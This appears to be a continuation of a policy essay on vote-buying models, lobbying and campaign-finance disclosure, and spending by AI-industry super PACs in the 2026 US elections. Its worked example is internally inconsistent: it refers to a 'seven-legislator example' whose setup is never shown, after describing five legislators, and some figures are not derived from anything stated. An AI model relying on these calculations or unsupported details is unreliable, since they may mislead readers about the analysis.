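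A buyer can read the roll call to check whether a legislator delivered the vote it paid for. James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli used this argument against open voting in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019). Before 1971, the US House decided many amendments without recording how each member voted. D'Angelo and Ranalli think recording those votes helped lobbyists more than the public, because lobbyists follow amendments closely and most voters don't.

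Secret votes would also stop constituents from punishing a legislator for her vote. In Dal Bó's example of the three neighbours, such punishment made each vote more expensive. Secrecy would therefore remove one protection against vote-buying while adding another. Congress could not easily adopt secret votes, because the Constitution lets a fifth of the members present in either chamber demand a recorded vote.

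Vardy and Morgan (2007), in *On the Buyability of Voting Bodies*, modelled a secret ballot as a rule that forces interest groups to pay for the outcome instead of individual votes. They found that secrecy works well against vote-buying when groups compete, but much less well when only one group is buying, because an unopposed buyer can promise every legislator a payment if the bill passes without needing to know how any of them voted.

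Secrecy can also change what a buyer pays for. If votes are secret, a legislator who opposes the bill could take money for a yes vote and then vote no. But the buyer can still see who turned up, so it can pay that legislator to stay away. Morgan and Vardy (2012) found in *Negative Vote Buying and the Secret Ballot* that a buyer facing a secret ballot does best to pay lukewarm opponents to stay at home and lukewarm supporters to vote. Under an open ballot, paying people to abstain is possible but never the best plan.

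In Morgan and Vardy's model, secrecy increases the share of voters who act against their own preferences. In an earlier version of the paper (2009), they wrote that secrecy may also make an election cheaper to buy.

Nineteenth-century elections provide some support for this. After Britain adopted the secret ballot in 1872, candidates appear to have moved money from buying votes to buying turnout. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser (1981) found more reports in rural New York newspapers of parties paying people to stay home after the ballot became secret than before.

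Legislators differ from these voters because constituents and party leaders expect them to attend. But absences can decide a vote, particularly in California, where an absence hurts a bill as much as a vote against it.

A buyer may not need to see individual votes. *Buying votes with imperfect local knowledge and a secret ballot* models a broker who keeps paying voters only if their group delivers enough votes for the broker's candidate. This can work when results are available for small groups, such as a seven-member committee. If one committee chair or speaker controls the bill, secrecy offers no protection, because the result shows what that person did.

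### What someone offered

A rival that can see a buyer's payments can target the legislators who received the least. Suppose five neutral legislators support an audit bill and a rival must win over two of them to defeat it. The buyer has given three of the five campaign help worth 10 units each and the others help worth 5 units each, for a total of 40.

If the rival can see who received what, it can win over the two weakest supporters for about 10 units. If it knows the amounts but not the names, and has to provide its own help before the vote, the cheapest way to be sure of winning is to give two legislators 10 units each, or 20 in total. A rival willing to spend up to 18 units would therefore try to win the vote if it could see the payments and give up if it couldn't. To be safe from a rival that can see everything, the buyer would have to give each legislator 9 units, or 45 in total, which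 is 5 more than it would need if the payments were hidden.

Visible offers can instead save the buyer money when no rival is bidding. They did so in Louis-Sidois and Musolff's three-member example because each member could see that her vote was unlikely to be decisive.

No disclosure rule requires anyone to publish a promise of help in return for a vote, and a written promise could be evidence of bribery. The closest public record is a super PAC's report of its election spending, due within 24 or 48 hours. A rival can use that report to see which legislators are receiving help and respond before the election.

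### Who paid

A legislator may lose support at home if voters learn that a company they dislike has helped her. Most of the bidding models leave this out. In *Vote Buying* (2009), for example, Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky assume that buying votes is "free of stigma".

The seven-legislator example shows how much that assumption can matter. The calculations below extend it for illustration and are not a published result. The rival would spend up to 18 units to defeat the audit bill, and the buyer's cheapest plan is to pay A to F a total of 45. The rival would then have to pay 6 units to win back each of them, and it needs three, for a total of 18.

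Now suppose voters learn about the buyer's payments but not the rival's, and every legislator who takes the buyer's money loses 2 units of support at home. Her buy-back price becomes the buyer's payment, plus her leaning, minus 2. To keep that price at 6, the buyer must pay each of the six members 2 units more. The payments rise to 5, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 14, a total of 57.

If the penalty is 4 units, the same six members cost 45 + 24 = 69 units and five members cost 48 + 20 = 68, so the buyer drops F. The penalty makes a larger coalition less attractive because the buyer must compensate each extra member for it. The buyer switches from six members to five once the penalty exceeds 3 units.

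If voters instead penalise only the rival's money by 2 units, the rival has to pay 2 units more to win back each member. The buyer can then pay each of the six members 2 units less, so its total falls from 45 to 33.

Equal penalties on both sides' money cancel out for any legislator whom both sides try to pay, because she loses the same 2 units whichever side's money she takes. The original payments therefore still protect the coalition, and the price does not rise above 45. The buyer can lower it to 44.5 by paying A nothing and raising the other five members' buy-back prices to 6.5. The rival would then have to offer A 5 units, 3 to overcome her leaning and 2 to cover the penalty, so the cheapest three members would cost it 5 + 6.5 + 6.5, or 18.

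| Penalty | Cost of a coalition of four | Five | Six | Seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71 | 48 | **45** | 49.5 |
| 2 on the buyer's money | 79 | 58 | **57** | 63 |
| 4 on the buyer's money | 87 | **68** | 69 | 75 |
| 2 on the rival's money | 63 | 38 | **33** | 36 |
| 2 on both sides' money | 71 | 48 | **44.5** | 47 |

(The figures show the cheapest way to protect each coalition, which sometimes means paying A nothing. Bold marks the coalition the buyer would choose.)

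Even equal penalties could raise the price if they were very large, because the buyer would have to compensate C and D for the penalty before they would vote yes. An unopposed buyer also pays more when voters penalise its money. It needs only C and D, and a 2-unit penalty raises their combined price from 3 to 7.

A higher price can reduce spending. A buyer that values the bill at 50 units would pay 45 without disclosure, but would give up if disclosure raised the price to 57. A researcher would then see spending fall to zero and could mistake that for evidence that votes had become cheaper.

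The model assumes that a legislator can refuse the money, but she can't refuse help from a super PAC, which spends without asking the candidate. She can disown the help in public, but voters may still blame her for it.

### What studies of disclosure rules have found

Experiments provide the clearest evidence that voters react to named funders, because researchers can choose at random who learns the names. In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an outside group's attack ad against a candidate. People who were also told about the group's donors supported the attacked candidate more than those who were not.

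Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler (2015) found in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* that attacks by unknown groups were more effective than attacks by candidates, and that revealing the groups' donors removed that advantage. Both experiments measured people's opinions soon after they saw an advertisement, so the effects may fade before an election. An analyst also can't convert results on an opinion scale into the amount of campaign help a legislator would need to make up for lost support.

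Disclosure may add little when voters can already learn who supports what. In *Information at the Margin* (2013), David Primo gave people various materials about a ballot measure. Information from disclosure reports did little to improve their knowledge of interest groups' positions beyond what they learned from the other materials.

Knowing a group's position can still help voters. Arthur Lupia surveyed 339 voters in Los Angeles County about five insurance measures on California's 1988 ballot. In *Shortcuts versus Encyclopedias* (1994), he reported that voters who knew little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed ones. An advertisement on AI policy gives voters this shortcut only if they can tell who paid for it and what the funder wants.

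Researchers have also compared US states with stricter and looser lobbying laws. David Lowery and Virginia Gray found in *How Some Rules Just Don't Matter* (1997) that the laws had little effect on the number of groups lobbying. Patrick Flavin found in *Lobbying Regulations and Political Equality in the American States* (2015) that policy reflected the opinions of richer and poorer citizens more equally in states with stricter laws. But states that choose strict lobbying laws may differ in other ways, and Flavin's measure of strictness covers more than disclosure, so his study is weak evidence that naming funders caused the difference.

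Audits from the 1970s provide better evidence, because the FEC chose at random which House members' campaign accounts to audit. Abby Wood and Christian Grose (2022) found that members whose audits revealed violations did worse afterwards. Voters may react less strongly to lawful help from an AI company than to a violation.

Research on the EU's Transparency Register mostly concerns who signs up. Justin Greenwood and Joanna Dreger (2013) estimated that the register, then voluntary, included about three quarters of the business organisations active in Brussels and about 60% of the NGOs. In 2024, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the register provided useful but limited information, partly because the duty to register applied only to meetings with the most senior officials. Neither study tested whether registration changed a law.

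None of these studies measured the price of a legislator's support before and after a disclosure rule changed. There is fair evidence that voters react when someone shows them a funder's name, but hardly any on how much more a funder must then offer for a legislator's support.

### Whether exposure made AI money more expensive in 2026

Data for Progress, a polling firm, and Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that supports strict AI rules, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received funding from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*. The poll may overstate the effect on votes, because its sponsor wanted candidates to refuse the money and because people often say a fact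 would change their vote when other things, such as a candidate's party, matter much more to them.

Few voters knew who the funders were. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported that only 9% of 2,035 adults in an April Politico poll had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. If only those 9% could react to the group's name, and three quarters of them did, disclosure would affect about 7% of adults. Public filings alone therefore create a small penalty, and an opponent has to advertise the connection to make it larger. Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, advised his party to make the industry's spending an issue.

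The advocacy group Demand Progress, which opposed the Great American AI Act, used FEC filings to build a website, AI Money Watch, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. The site tracks the races Leading the Future spends on but not Public First's. If voters see only one network's spending, only that side bears the penalty, which suggests that support could become cheaper for the other side.

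In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican senator Darline Graham after calling her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's network had backed Graham. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also cites a *Fortune* count of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either that network or Public First's lost. Since Public First's Republicans lost too, a bad year for the party explains the losses better than anger at one set of donors.

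Voters could also have disliked AI itself, regardless of who paid for the advertisements. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Stan reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. Andrews's nickname for Graham also concerned data centres, so a voter could have acted on it without knowing about any super PAC.

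A Cook Political Report poll of 37 competitive House districts found that voters viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one. The firm's editor, Amy Walter, interpreted the wider results as a "repudiation of the entire political system", according to Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*.

*The New York Times* found that candidates backed by the four main AI super PACs almost always won, according to Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. The committees had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans. Many of those candidates ran in safe seats and might have won even if the help lost them some support. Democrat Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, still emphasised "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal legislation.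 NDTV Profit describes that position as generally in line with that of the Leading the Future network.

The donors' withdrawals are better evidence that exposure did harm, but it harmed the people giving the money. Greg Brockman cancelled his second $25 million gift after complaints from OpenAI's staff, who knew about the first partly because super PACs must name their donors. Ron Conway also said he would stop giving. In June, OpenAI publicly denied any affiliation with Leading the Future, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no plans to donate in the 2026 elections (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*).

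Altman said he wanted money out of politics in general, and by October he was also saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A donor who believes that has reason to stop giving even if nobody criticises him. Brockman had already given $25 million before he withdrew, so exposure limited his spending but did not prevent it.

Exposure may have increased the other side's budget as well. Public First Action's organisers attributed the $80 million they had raised to a backlash against Leading the Future's attacks, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But the group has an interest in describing its donations as a popular reaction, and a quarter of the money came from Anthropic.

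A larger rival budget can raise the price of support just as a voter penalty does. In the seven-legislator example, a 2-unit penalty raises the buyer's price from 45 to 57. The price would also be 57 with no penalty if the rival were willing to spend 24 units instead of 18. An analyst who found that support had become more expensive in 2026 would therefore need other evidence to work out why.

Researchers could separate the two by telling a random sample of a legislator's constituents which AI network had helped her, then comparing their support for her with that of her other constituents. Telling another group about help from a different industry would show whether AI money is especially unpopular.

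### Reporting lobbying by bill and position

Federal rules could require each organisation to report its lobbying spending by bill and say which side it took. Wisconsin already makes organisations estimate how they divided their lobbying time between bills, and Colorado and Iowa make lobbyists state their positions on them.

Such a rule would show how much of Anthropic's $2.11 million for the third quarter of 2026 went to frontier AI bills. Voters could more easily connect a company to a cause, and a rival could more easily estimate how much the company is willing to pay. The rule would not reveal which legislators received help.

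A lobbyist often discusses several bills in one meeting, so companies could fairly object that dividing their spending by bill would be partly guesswork. A rough estimate for each bill would still be more useful than a single total covering export controls, children's safety and data centres. GAO could compare the estimates with calendars and invoices in its annual checks.

A company could also register as neutral and let its trade group oppose the bill. None of the large platforms took a public position on SB 53, for example, while several trade groups opposed it. The rule would therefore have to require trade groups to name the members who paid for work on each bill, or it would miss much of the opposition.

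### Filing while a bill can still change

Scott Wiener made his last amendments to SB 53 on 5 September 2025, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. California's lobbying reports for July to September were not due until 31 October, so voters couldn't use them to question either man before the bill became law.

The federal delay can be longer. A company that pays a lobbyist on 1 October doesn't have to report it until 20 January, 111 days later. If it had to report monthly, with 10 days to file, the longest delay would be about 41 days. Even that could be too slow for the last week of a legislative session, when 48-hour reports like those super PACs file would be more useful.

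Frequent reports cost small groups proportionately more. Suppose the extra paperwork costs every organisation $4,000 a year. That is 5% of an $80,000 annual lobbying budget, but about 0.05% of what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring frequent reports only from organisations that spend more than, say, $250,000 a quarter.

Faster filing would also help rivals respond. In the Groseclose–Snyder model, this raises the price the first mover has to pay for support. Neither side has to be a company, though, and a small advocacy group might not want a well-funded opponent to know that it had just started working on a bill.

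### Naming the donors behind nonprofits

The DISCLOSE Act would require groups that spend at least $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave them $10,000 or more. It would also trace money that passes from one group to another. Democrats have introduced versions repeatedly since 2010. In September 2022, the Senate split 49 to 49 on whether to advance one, short of the 60 votes needed. Any version still pending will expire when this Congress ends in early January. In the next Congress, supporters would still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill.

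Arizona voters approved a similar rule for state elections in 2022. It makes groups that run large campaigns identify the original source of donations above $5,000, even if the money went through intermediaries. Opponents have challenged it in court.

Such a rule could affect both AI networks by revealing who gave to Build American AI and who besides Anthropic gave to Public First Action, if those groups' spending counted as election spending. Campaigns about data centres or legislation might not count, so a legislature that wanted to trace their funding might need a broader rule.

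The strongest objection to disclosure is that naming donors can expose them to retaliation. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the NAACP's membership list, because members whose names became known had lost jobs and faced violence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. An engineer at an AI company might reasonably fear for her job if her employer learned that she had funded a campaign for stricter rules.

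Disclosure can deter small donors too. In a survey experiment published in 2014, Raymond La Raja found that some people became less willing to give when they learned their names would be public, especially if people around them held different political views.

Supporters of disclosure can answer much of this by setting high thresholds and exempting groups that can show a real risk of threats. A $10,000 threshold would leave most small donors anonymous while revealing those who could finance much of a campaign. The Supreme Court has also treated election spending differently from membership lists. In *Citizens United*, eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements, and super PACs already name anyone who gives them more than $200 a year.

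If donors to one side are more easily frightened, though, naming them could make support cheaper for the other side. In the seven-legislator example, a rival whose donors left might have only 12 units to spend instead of 18. The buyer's price would then fall from 45 to 33, even if voters paid no attention to the names.

Groups can also move their money to where a new rule doesn't apply. Congress tightened lobbying disclosure in 2007, and OpenSecrets' count of registered federal lobbyists fell from nearly 15,000 that year to about 12,000 in 2013. Some of those who left the register probably stopped lobbying, but others may have done similar work under titles that didn't require registration. Sledge reports that the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC moved its election spending "underground" during the 2026 campaign.

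If a buyer can hide its payments, disclosure can raise the price only so far. In the example, a 2-unit penalty costs the buyer 12 units. If the buyer could hide its payments by routing them through a nonprofit for an extra 5 units, it would do so, and the price would rise only to 50. Closing that route would matter more than raising the penalty, because while the route is open the buyer would pay the same extra 5 units however much voters disliked its name.
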